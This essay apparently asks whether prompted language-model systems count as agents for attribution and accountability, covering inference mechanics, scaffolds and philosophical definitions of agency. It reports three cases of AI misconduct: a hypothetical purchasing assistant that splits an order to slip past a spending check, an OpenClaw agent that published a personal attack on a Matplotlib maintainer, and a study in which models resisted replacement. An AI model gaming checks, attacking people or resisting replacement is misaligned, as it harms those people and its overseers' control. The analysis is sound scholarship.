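# Whether AI systems that act only when prompted can be unified agents for attribution and accountability

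## How a prompted AI system runs, and which thing might be the agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do most of the products that companies now sell as AI agents, which write software, answer customers or order supplies with little help from a person. Most of these chatbots and agents are *prompted systems*. They compute only when an input calls them, and while idle they do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

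People talk about prompted AI systems much as they talk about colleagues. They give an assistant a goal, monitor it, and ask who is to blame when it orders the wrong thing. This assumes that one thing had the goal, took the action, and can answer for it afterwards. Such a thing is usually called an agent. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a prompted system contains an agent or is one, and a fair amount of the disagreement depends on facts about how the system runs.

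### One call, from input to output

A *call* is one run of a model, from when an input arrives to when the output ends. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024), a philosophical study of whether language models are agents, describes a GPT-3 call in seven steps. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but its successors have the same basic design.

Software first splits the input into tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. "Elephants don't play" makes five. Each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers that places it near tokens of related meaning, and a further signal marks its position in the sentence. The lists then pass through 96 blocks of arithmetic. In each block, an attention step passes information between tokens, so that a verb can be linked to a distant subject, and a second network processes the result. The final output is a probability for each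 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, perhaps "chess", and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the procedure on the longer text to get the next token. The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-output token or the text reaches a maximum length. Nothing more happens until another input arrives.

All this arithmetic uses the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, and leaves them exactly as they were. *PrefillShare* (2026), an engineering paper, gives the process in one line:

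$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid X,\,y_{<t};\,\theta)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the output of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before step $t$, and $\theta$ the weights. The probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the input and the tokens before it. The output grows by one token at each step while $\theta$ stays fixed.

To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software stores intermediate results in the KV cache. For each token, at each attention step, the model computes a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the key as an index to the kind of information present and the value as the information itself; later tokens match against the keys and draw in the values. A call has two phases: *prefill*, in which the model processes the input and fills the cache, and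 *decode*, in which it produces the output one token at a time and adds to the cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put the cache's size at roughly 40 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) for an input of 128,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters.

### What is left when the call ends

When the output ends, the software discards the numbers that passed through the blocks, but the text remains. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from work at the Chinese company Tencent, describes agent systems in which the application that runs the agent keeps this text. The model is "stateless across requests", meaning that it keeps nothing from one request to the next. After each reply, the application therefore adds the reply, the results of any tools the reply called for and any new instruction from the user, and sends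 the model the entire conversation again. In agent sessions reported by vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, the median session ran to 43 turns, and the median input was 142,000 tokens, compared with a median output of only 444.

The KV cache may or may not outlast the call. In a post on chatbots and personhood, the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a practice in which the server frees the memory as soon as it completes a reply, then recalculates the whole history when the next message arrives. Li and colleagues document that many newer systems keep the cache for a while or move it between machines. This is useful because turns usually follow closely. In the Tencent records, the median gap between two requests in a session was 20.8 seconds, and 80.6 per cent of requests could reuse at least 90 per cent of their prompt. Losing the cache has little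 effect beyond the extra computing time, because the same model can rebuild it almost exactly from the transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin point out. A different model cannot use the cache at all, because keys and values are meaningful only relative to the weights that produced them.

Anything that has to last for days is stored in the *scaffold*, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools, permissions and triggers. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) formally models a scaffold's state as including conversation history, external memory, retrieved documents and policy flags, none of which is part of the language model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a system to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself. The comparison fits the memory file well, but it overstates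 the system's continuity, because Shelby goes on living between notes while the model runs only when prompted.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

Critics often call language models reactive, a word that covers three separate claims. The first is that something outside the system has to start it. The second is that it keeps no state, so nothing in one call affects the next. The third is that it has no aims of its own and only does what the input specifies. Barandiaran and Almendros first use the word for the lack of stored information. A few pages later, in a single passage, they conflate the system's dependence on the prompt, its lack of memory and its lack of desires, goals or purposes.

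A system that acts only when prompted can still keep information between prompts, and a system that acts unprompted may keep none. A shop's database does nothing until a query arrives, yet it holds every order since the shop opened. A simple smoke alarm tests the air all day without being prompted and keeps no record of the last test. A language model with a memory file is like the database. It runs only when called, but what it saves during one call can affect a later one.

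It is harder to say whether a system that acts only when prompted has aims of its own. Beckmann and Butlin report an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude while it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". An internal feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the second line began, attention carried it forward from token to token, and the line ended in "rabbit". This is something like a plan, even though the system need not keep anything after the reply is complete. It is weak evidence that the system has its own aims, because the user had asked for the rhyme. But training also gives models more durable dispositions. The helpful assistant shows much the same values across conversations, and because these come from the weights, a system can favour some outcomes over others without memory between calls, whoever wrote the prompt. Whether dispositions that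 a company trained into a system count as its own is a separate question. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that they do not, because the system does not generate its own norms.

What starts the system depends on where one draws its boundary. A scaffold can contain a timer that calls the model every hour, or it can feed each output back as the next input so that a task runs all night. Something outside the model still starts every call, but once somebody has started the scaffold, nothing outside the model and scaffold together needs to do so. The same installation is therefore reactive if "the system" means the model, and much less so if it means the model and scaffold together.

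### One conversation, many machines

Most commercial AI systems don't run on a single computer, so the computer can't be used to fix the agent's boundary. Rethink Priorities explains that because processors are expensive and users pause between messages, a provider runs many identical copies of the model and a load balancer distributes incoming messages among them. The post compares this to an agency of cloned writers: each line you send may go to a different writer, who reads the script so far and adds the next line. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation with one step processed in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California.

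Even a single call may run on more than one machine. Some deployments run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, and send the cache from the first group to the second. Zou and colleagues propose a design in which one machine can hold a session's cache while a less busy one does the computing. A big model may need many machines anyway. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) describes running DeepSeek on 12 machines with eight graphics processors each.

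A single processor can also handle requests from different users at the same instant, such as a stranger's tax question and an order for paper. To keep the processors busy, the software groups these requests into batches. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) reports that all the requests in a batch share a single pass through the model, which produces one token for each request that is in its decode phase. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) asks what would follow if computations of this kind gave rise to consciousness. On one view, many minds could be interwoven in a cluster of processors, and on another, there could be at most one. Shiller finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

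### Candidates for the agent

The terms for the remaining possibilities come mostly from recent philosophy of mind. The *model* is the trained network, defined by its architecture and fixed weights. Many conversations share it, which makes it easy to identify. But it is hard to attribute any particular goal to the model, because it is used for many unrelated goals at once. A *physical instance* is a particular piece of hardware running the model over a period. It has the drawbacks already described, because it may process only one turn of a conversation and handles other conversations at the same time.

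A *virtual instance* is one model running on one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. It ends when a different model takes over, for example when a service switches from its standard model to a slower reasoning model partway through the conversation. A *thread* is a series of virtual instances, possibly of different models, that carry on the same conversation one after another, so it continues through such a switch. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues for a candidate like a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think that a different model means a different mind.

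A *persona* is a stable pattern of character and values that a model can display in many conversations. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that such a character and the thing that bears it can each persist without the other. A new conversation can show the familiar character at once, with no link to any earlier conversation, and one continuing conversation can lose it. The widest candidate for the agent is the *model plus scaffold*, which includes the memory file, tools, permissions and triggers, along with whatever model they currently call.

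Asking the system which of these it is does not help much, because its answer depends on how it was trained. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on plain statements of identity, such as that the model is its weight file, after removing every preference and value judgement from the training text. The models that learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. When an identical copy would keep running elsewhere, they approved their own shutdown in 74 per cent of cases, against 47 per cent for the untrained models. The answer can also change without retraining. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that in persistent agents, the scaffold and the interaction history affect which identity is associated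 with the word "I".

### The purchasing assistant

Suppose that on Monday an office manager tells a purchasing assistant to keep paper in stock for under 500 euros a month. The scaffold writes the instruction to a memory file, the reply ends, and the assistant is idle. The provider then replaces the model with a newer one. On Thursday the stockroom software sends an alert that paper is low, which triggers a call. The newer model reads the memory file and prepares a 900-euro order. The company's spending check blocks any single order above 500 euros. To pass this check, the model splits the order into two of 450 euros each, and both go through.

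The candidates differ in whether the same one was present on both days.

| Candidate | Same one on Monday and Thursday? |
|---|---|
| Model | No; the provider replaced it |
| Physical instance | No; even on the same hardware, a different model was running |
| Virtual instance | No; Monday's ended with the old model |
| Thread | Doubtful; Thursday's call inherited a memory file and not the conversation itself |
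| Persona | Yes, if the newer model displays the same character and values |
| Model plus scaffold | Yes, if it can survive the replacement of its model |

It is unclear whose goal this was. The manager stated a goal on Monday, and the memory file preserved the wording. The newer model then produced orders that followed the instruction to get paper but broke the budget by getting around the spending check, which nobody had asked it to do.

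A supervisor can find the fault only by looking at the instruction and both of Thursday's orders together. Monday's conversation contains nothing wrong, and each order is acceptable on its own.

Who is accountable for the split order? The model that took the manager's instruction is out of service. The model that split the order never dealt with the manager, and its run on the stock alert ended once the orders had gone out. The manager, the company, and the firms that supplied the model and the scaffold are all still there.

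## Definitions of agency, and whether being triggered rules a system out

The purchasing assistant ran twice in one week, for perhaps a minute each time, and did nothing in between. Some definitions of "agent" easily cover it, and others exclude it because of the gap. The definitions differ partly because engineers needed a name for programs that choose what to do next, while philosophers wanted to distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them.

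### Four general definitions

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the broadest definition in common use. It counts as an agent whatever we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. The purchasing assistant's sensors are the messages and files that reach it, and its actuators are the tools that write notes and place orders, so it is an agent on both Monday and Thursday. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. That function does not depend on what happens between percepts, so idle time makes no difference to whether a system is an agent.

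On Thursday the model received only the stock alert and the memory file, not the rest of Monday's conversation, so a function over the whole history describes the model plus scaffold better than the model alone. The definition is also very broad, since a motion-activated light switch meets it. Russell and Norvig accept this, and offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

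*Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser 1996) distinguishes autonomous agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program takes input and produces output, but it does not meet this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and after each run it goes into what the paper calls a coma until something calls it again.

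The purchasing assistant goes into the same coma, but unlike the payroll program, it affects its own later input. Its orders change the stock level that sets off the next alert, and on Thursday the model read the note saved on Monday. If "over time" means running continuously, the assistant fails. If it means a series of actions in which earlier ones affect later ones, the model plus scaffold passes, but the model alone does not. The manager supplied the assistant's aim, but Franklin and Graesser can hardly exclude it for lacking "its own agenda", because they count a thermostat as a very simple kind of agent even though someone else chose its temperature setting.

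Philosophers have mostly defined agency in terms of intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the work of Anscombe and Davidson established the standard conception, on which a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. The same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know about, you alert the burglar unintentionally, but it is still something you did. Similarly, the assistant might split an order intentionally and break the monthly budget unintentionally, and both would be its acts, provided it has beliefs and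 desires.

That proviso is the difficult part, though idleness has little to do with the difficulty. Beliefs and desires are states, and people keep them while asleep. Someone who decides on Monday to buy paper still intends to buy it while sleeping that night. So a gap in activity does not by itself count against the assistant, as long as something preserves the relevant state through the gap. The memory file preserves the words, but realists about mental states, who are the majority among defenders of the standard theory, would probably say that a sentence in a file is no more a desire than a shopping list on a fridge is, though the model that reads it might have something like a desire during the call. Followers of Dennett ask instead whether attributing beliefs and desires helps to predict behaviour. A later section covers formal versions of this test.

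The standard theory also allows an outside event to trigger an agent's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that agency involves the initiation of action by the agent. For most defenders of the standard theory, initiation is causation by the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions, and an outside event may come earlier in the chain. If a phone rings and I pick it up because I want to know who is calling, the ringing started the process, but answering was still my action. Ginet, O'Connor, Lowe and others disagree. They hold that an agent has a power to initiate that reasons and intentions cannot account for, so an agent may act spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. A prompted system very likely lacks such a power, but so does a program started by a clock, so this stricter view gives no reason to treat the two differently.

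Floridi defines agency without reference to mental states and treats current AI as a form of agency without intelligence. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes this as a non-standard view in which agency lies on a spectrum. Floridi's view builds on criteria that he and Sanders set out in 2004. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

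The purchasing assistant is interactive. It is adaptable in one respect, because Monday's note altered the response to Thursday's alert even though the weights of each model stayed fixed. Being prompted matters for autonomy, because the model does not change state between calls. However, Floridi and Sanders always judge a system at a chosen *level of abstraction*, meaning a set of things to observe about it. A state change that the scaffold's clock sets off is internal only if the observer counts the clock as part of the system, so Floridi and Sanders would call the installation autonomous at one level and not at another.

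### Accounts that grade or sort agency

More recent authors have largely stopped treating agency as a yes-or-no question. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes each system along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without relying on an intermediary), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Two systems can therefore differ without either being more of an agent overall. Minimal goal-directedness is easy to satisfy, since attributing goals to the system only has to be useful for predicting, understanding or controlling it. Intentionality is more demanding, and Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons would together be enough for it.

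In Dung's account, whether a system needs a trigger bears on its autonomy. A system has minimal autonomy if it can initiate its own behaviour, and Dung contrasts ChatGPT, which starts only when someone prompts it, with animals and computer-controlled characters in video games. But someone has to launch the game before its characters do anything, so the difference must be that they don't need a separate prompt for each stretch of behaviour. Dung also specifies that the outside intervention is *intentional*. On Monday the manager intentionally started the purchasing assistant. On Thursday an automatic alert started it, and no person was involved until the orders had gone through. Taken literally, the account makes Thursday's run more autonomous than Monday's, although the model did the same kind of computing both times. A low score for autonomy also doesn't lower a system's score on the other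 four dimensions of agency. For example, the assistant places orders itself, which gives it more efficacy than a chatbot that only advises a buyer.

In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities of agents. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions; has goals; assigns expected values to the available behaviours; selects and initiates one; plans and monitors itself; and learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. The seventh capacity is autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six more or less independently of outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. Their low-end examples are a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light and find somewhere to anchor, and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, periodically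 sets off to check for dust and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent".

The purchasing assistant does better than the vacuum cleaner at representation and planning. It is weak on learning, because nobody has said that it checks whether an order turned out as expected. It is also weak on independence, but Chai and Railton do not count the manager's instruction against it. They note that people currently specify most of the goals of AI systems, and treat this as a fact about present systems rather than part of the general idea of agency.

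In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) aim for a measure of agency that regulators could use and that is separate from intelligence. It has three dimensions. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without stopping to ask. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing strategy when an approach fails. None of these concerns who or what starts the system. By this measure, the split order is a sign of high agency, because the model found a way around an obstacle without asking anyone.

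Boddy and Joseph propose to read the three quantities from inside the model. For each dimension they would train a probe, a simple linear test on the model's internal activations, and use a second probe to push the activations in the desired direction:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha_d\,v_{d,\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction associated with dimension $d$, and $\alpha_d$ sets the strength of the intervention. An operator could then reduce, for example, the independence of an agent that works on critical infrastructure. Boddy and Joseph proposed this method but had not tested it. In a prompted system, activations exist only during a call, so the method has nothing to measure while the system is idle. A goal stored in a memory file would not show up in the activations until a later call reads the file.

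Fourie sorts agency by type rather than by degree. An agent's nature is moral or legal, its mode is individual or collective, and its locus is human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company that owns property and signs contracts is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency. If the purchasing assistant were a legal agent, its agency would be individual and non-human, a combination Fourie calls controversial. None of these categories depends on continuing activity. Legal agency is the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties by acting, so a newborn has legal personhood but little or no legal agency, however active it may be.

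### The activation problem

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, focuses on the decision to start acting. Current agents are good at working out what to do and how to do it once they have a task. Ferreira's "activation problem" is the earlier question of whether anything should be done now, and if so, when and in what way. The paper's example is a personal assistant that notices, within a short interval, a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a health alert that its user has not moved for hours. If the assistant interrupts the user three times, it has failed, even though it perceived everything correctly.

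The proposed solution is a gate. The agent holds standing commitments, and at each moment $t$ it works out how ready each commitment $i$ is to become behaviour, written $\lambda_{i,t}$. It also works out how high the bar for doing anything should be in the present situation, written $\vartheta_t$. A commitment can lead to a decision only when

$$\lambda_{i,t}>\vartheta_t .$$

The threshold rises with risk, uncertainty and how disruptive an interruption would be, and falls with urgency. Meeting it means only that the situation warrants a decision, which may be to wait or do nothing. Behaviour is *proactive* if it meets the threshold and serves no current instruction from somebody with authority.

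Ferreira keeps this separate from the minimum for being an agent, which has five elements: lasting commitments, perception of a situation, some weighing of how much the situation matters, selection within constraints, and revision based on results. A stateless chatbot doesn't meet the weighing requirement, because it judges each input without anything retained from earlier ones. A chat assistant with memory and tools, which weighs the likely effect of a tool call before making it, barely qualifies, although it answers only when prompted. Ferreira also scores both on nine general features of agency, with half marks for partial presence. The chatbot gets 33 per cent and the assistant 39, so a single half mark decides which one is an agent, which is a weak basis for a boundary. Ferreira partly concedes this by asking scorers to flag any case in which one borderline element settles the result,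 and reports no experiments testing whether different scorers agree.

Most of these accounts, then, leave room for an agent that is idle between calls, and the purchasing assistant comes out differently on each.

| Account | Continuing activity needed? | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | No | An agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, if "over time" means running continuously | Model fails; model plus scaffold passes on the looser reading |
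| Standard theory of action | No, though beliefs and desires must last | An agent only if it has beliefs and desires |
| Floridi and Sanders | State changes without outside input, for autonomy | Depends on whether the clock and other triggers count as part of it |
| Dung | Only for the autonomy dimension | Low autonomy, some goal-directedness and efficacy |
| Chai and Railton | No; independence is a matter of degree | Strong on planning, weak on learning |
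| Boddy and Joseph | No | High independence and persistence on Thursday |
| Fourie | No | A controversial type of agent, if one at all |
| Ferreira | Not for the minimum; yes for complete agency | Minimal agent if it weighs what an order would do |

### The same call, started by a clerk or by a clock

Imagine two offices with the same purchasing software, model and memory files. At nine every morning, the model receives the text "Check the stock report and order anything that is low." A clerk types it in one office, and a timer sends it in the other. In the formula given earlier for a single call, the output depends on the input and the weights, not on who or what sent the input. If the software also uses the same random draws, the two models produce the same tokens and place the same orders.

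When two offices run the same model on the same prompt, one using a timer to send it and the other a clerk to type it, any agency in the model's run is present in both. Someone who thinks only the timed system is an agent therefore has to find a difference outside the run. The obvious candidate is that the timed system starts itself. As with any scaffold, though, this is true only if the system includes the timer as well as the model. If it can include the timer, it could equally include the clerk, and then both systems start themselves.

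I think the timer does more than move the boundary, because it also changes what the installation can do, wherever we draw that boundary. When the clerk is on sick leave, the first office runs out of paper and the second does not, because the timed installation responds to low stock even on days when no one has thought about paper. It has gained some autonomy on Dung's account and come closer to acting over time on Franklin and Graesser's.

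A timer gives a system more occasions to use the capacities it already has, but no new capacities. Nobody would call a payroll program an agent because a timer runs it on the last Friday of each month. A robot vacuum cleaner has a modest claim to agency because it maps the room and adjusts to the dust, and one that only switched itself on every morning would have a much weaker claim.

The opposite test gives a similar result. A doctor on call may sleep until the phone rings, then drive to the hospital and operate, and nobody attributes the operation to the phone. Someone who believes that triggers exclude agency will reply that the doctor could also have got up without a call, while the typed system could never have started without its clerk. That reply is fair, but it shifts the objection from what started this particular act to whether the system can start anything by itself. A timed system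 can, but only at nine o'clock, while a person can get up at any hour for many reasons. The doctor and the timed office therefore differ in the range of conditions under which they can start acting, unless one holds that an agent must itself be the source of its activity, a condition that belongs to the argument from self-maintenance.

The case changes more when the system can reset its own timer. Suppose the model notices that deliveries now take four days and reschedules its next run from Monday to Friday. Explaining why it ran on Friday then requires citing what it worked out on an earlier run. The system now determines when it acts, which is a much better reason to count the timer as part of the agent than the fact that the timer is on the same computer. If nothing in the installation can alter the timer, it is more like an external trigger such as sunrise.

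Ferreira makes a related distinction between two kinds of scheduled event. Some produce the behaviour directly. A rule such as "below ten packs, order twenty" settles in advance whether to act, when, and how, so Ferreira calls the resulting order triggered, rather than commanded or proactive. Other events only wake the system so that it can assess the situation. Such a tick "decides nothing about whether, when, or in what mode", so the behaviour that follows can be proactive even though a clock set it off.

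The stockroom software had no authority to instruct the purchasing assistant, so its alert on Thursday counts as evidence, not as an instruction. Monday's instruction authorised later purchases but did not require this one. If the model considered whether the situation called for an order and then placed it, the order was proactive. Because it also exceeded the budget, and so fell outside what the manager had permitted, Ferreira would call it "proactive but ungoverned". If the scaffold was wired so that every alert led to an order, the order was merely triggered. Both cases could produce identical invoices. Ferreira therefore wants systems to record each evaluation of the gate, including those that led to no action, because a system that considered acting and held back looks the same from outside as one that was never activated.

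### How OpenClaw wakes a model

Scheduled waking became familiar to the public in early 2026 through OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and a computer's command line. *The Lobster in the Machine*, a United Nations University explainer, points out that earlier tools for building agents required coding, while anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw.

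An OpenClaw agent has a background process that runs all the time on the user's own machine or a rented one. This process is ordinary software with no language model in it, and it receives messages and keeps a schedule with two kinds of entry. A *heartbeat* calls the model at a regular interval, typically every half hour, with a standing request to check a short list for anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement and the user gets no message. A *cron job*, named after the Unix scheduler, calls the model at a set time with a particular task. In both cases the process assembles the input from the agent's personality file, its saved notes and the entry's text. The session then runs like any other, and when it ends the process waits for the next entry.

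A heartbeat is close to Ferreira's tick, and a cron job can be closer to a fixed trigger, depending on how much its text leaves open. The part of the installation that tracks the time is therefore active continuously, but the part that can read a report or write a complaint is idle nearly all the time. One version of the default personality file, SOUL.md, describes this in the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh" and "These files _are_ your memory."

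### The Matplotlib incident

That version belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which became briefly famous in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which Shambaugh explains that coding agents had flooded the project with poor contributions, so its maintainers required that a human who understood the changes stand behind any new code. According to Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026), an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement, in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice.

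Most of the first-hand evidence comes from The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series that Shambaugh wrote as events unfolded and that quotes the operator's statement at length. The attack was about 1,100 words long, drew on research into Shambaugh personally, and got some facts wrong. The agent later published an apology. With a reader's help, Shambaugh also reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. He reports in a second post on The Shamblog that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period.

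The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the whole thing a social experiment. MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single model was the agent throughout. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had told it to set up and manage its own cron reminders to check for mentions, find projects, submit code and answer comments, and to do the same "for almost everything". The operator also told it to keep a blog, so that the operator could read about its work there instead of getting messages.

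The operator supervised the agent very little. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody reviewed the post before it appeared. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it is presumably missing a "not", since the sentences around it are denials. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator only advised it to act more professionally. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

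The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the tricks people normally use to get round a model's safety training. Nobody has established who wrote which lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

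It is unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The unbroken 59-hour run of activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, because the operator could send messages at any time and the only logs available cover the agent's public activity on GitHub. The operator is anonymous and had reasons to play down any involvement. The agent's own testimony is little help, because in one comment it said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely on it much.

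If the most likely version is right, every call in the affair was triggered by a reminder, a notification or a short message from the operator. The trigger explains why a model ran shortly after Shambaugh closed the request, but not why the run produced a personal attack rather than a polite question or a fix for another project. Explaining that requires looking at the personality file, the record of the rejected code and the dispositions of whichever model was in use. The agent also managed its own reminders, so earlier calls produced some of the triggers. On this evidence it would be odd to deny that MJ Rathbun was an agent on the grounds that something always triggered it. There may be other reasons to deny it, since the aim of contributing code came from the operator, and the agent's pursuit of that aim depended on a person who kept the machine running and paid for the models.

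### Agents left running without a task

MJ Rathbun had a task. Running a model in a loop without one is a cleaner way to find out what the model contributes once something keeps triggering it. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, with 18 runs across six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. In each run, a model reasoned and acted in repeated cycles, with a memory that persisted between cycles and its own output returned as feedback.

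Szeider found that the agents settled into one of three patterns rather than stopping or producing noise. Some started projects and worked on them over several cycles. Some investigated their own thinking methodically, for instance by setting themselves tests, and others built one theory on another about the nature of their own existence. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models fell into the same one in every run. This suggests that a prompted system can have leanings its input does not specify. It is better evidence for this than the rhyming couplet, because nobody had set the agents a task and the models still differed consistently.

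However, eighteen runs is a small sample, and the models were still prompted even though they had no assigned task. The prompt had to tell each model that it was an agent with a memory and nothing in particular to do, and such a description may well lead a model to write about itself. The models chose what to work on, but the experimenter built the loop that kept calling them and could end it at any time.

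## The argument that an agent must maintain itself

The purchasing assistant can sit idle from Monday to Thursday and lose nothing, because its files stay on the disk. A bacterium that shut down in the same way would normally fall apart. *Enactivists*, who explain minds by how living bodies act to keep themselves going, think this difference decides whether something is an agent. They would not count the assistant as an agent even if a timer woke it every minute.

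What Fourie calls the most widely used form of their argument comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They reviewed definitions from AI, robotics and biology, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser, and found that most rely on words like "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. What the definitions share is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. The argument works out what that involves:

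1. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment.
2. A system is distinct from its environment either because it marks itself off or because an observer draws the line.
3. An observer who draws the line is an agent too. If that agent also needed an observer, and so on, the explanation would never end.
4. So an agent must define its own individuality (the *individuality* condition).
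5. A system does something by itself only if it is an active source of its dealings with the environment (*interactional asymmetry*).
6. It acts according to a norm only if the norm is its own. A standard that an observer applies to it does not count.
7. A system has norms of its own when its survival depends on what happens to it and what it does, so that some outcomes are good or bad for it (*normativity*).
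8. So an agent is a self-maintaining system that regulates its dealings with the environment by norms that arise from its own conditions of survival.

### What the conditions mean

The table, pen, paper, computer and lamp in an office make up a workplace, but only because somebody finds it useful to group them. In a 1968 essay, the philosopher Hans Jonas described the identity of any artefact as something people *accord* to it, which lasts as long as they remember the thing and go on treating it as one. The identity of a living thing, by contrast, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", because an organism keeps remaking its own body and boundary whether or not anyone is watching. The regress in the third step follows from this contrast, because if every identity had to be accorded by something else, whatever accorded it would need an identity accorded by something else in turn.

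It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. One idea is that an agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Another is to look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. That does badly with a diver, whose fall from a cliff is physically almost the same as the fall of somebody who slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on *modulation*, which they write as

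$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\subseteq Q .$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not, because over some interval $T$ the system's state changes $p$, a part of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles do this when they push the diver off solid ground into free fall, after which gravity produces the descent. An agent has to be able to make such changes at certain times, "but not necessarily always", so it can be inactive for most of the day and still meet the condition.

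Finally, a norm is something an agent can fail to meet, so gravity is not a norm for a planet, which can't fail to obey it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it isn't subject to any norm of the person's own.

### How a bacterium meets them

It may seem odd that chemistry could produce a norm. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a simple example, a protocell, which is a precursor of a living cell. Three substances, $A$, $B$ and $C$, keep remaking one another:

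$$A\rightarrow B+W,\qquad B\rightarrow C+M,\qquad C+F\rightarrow 2A .$$

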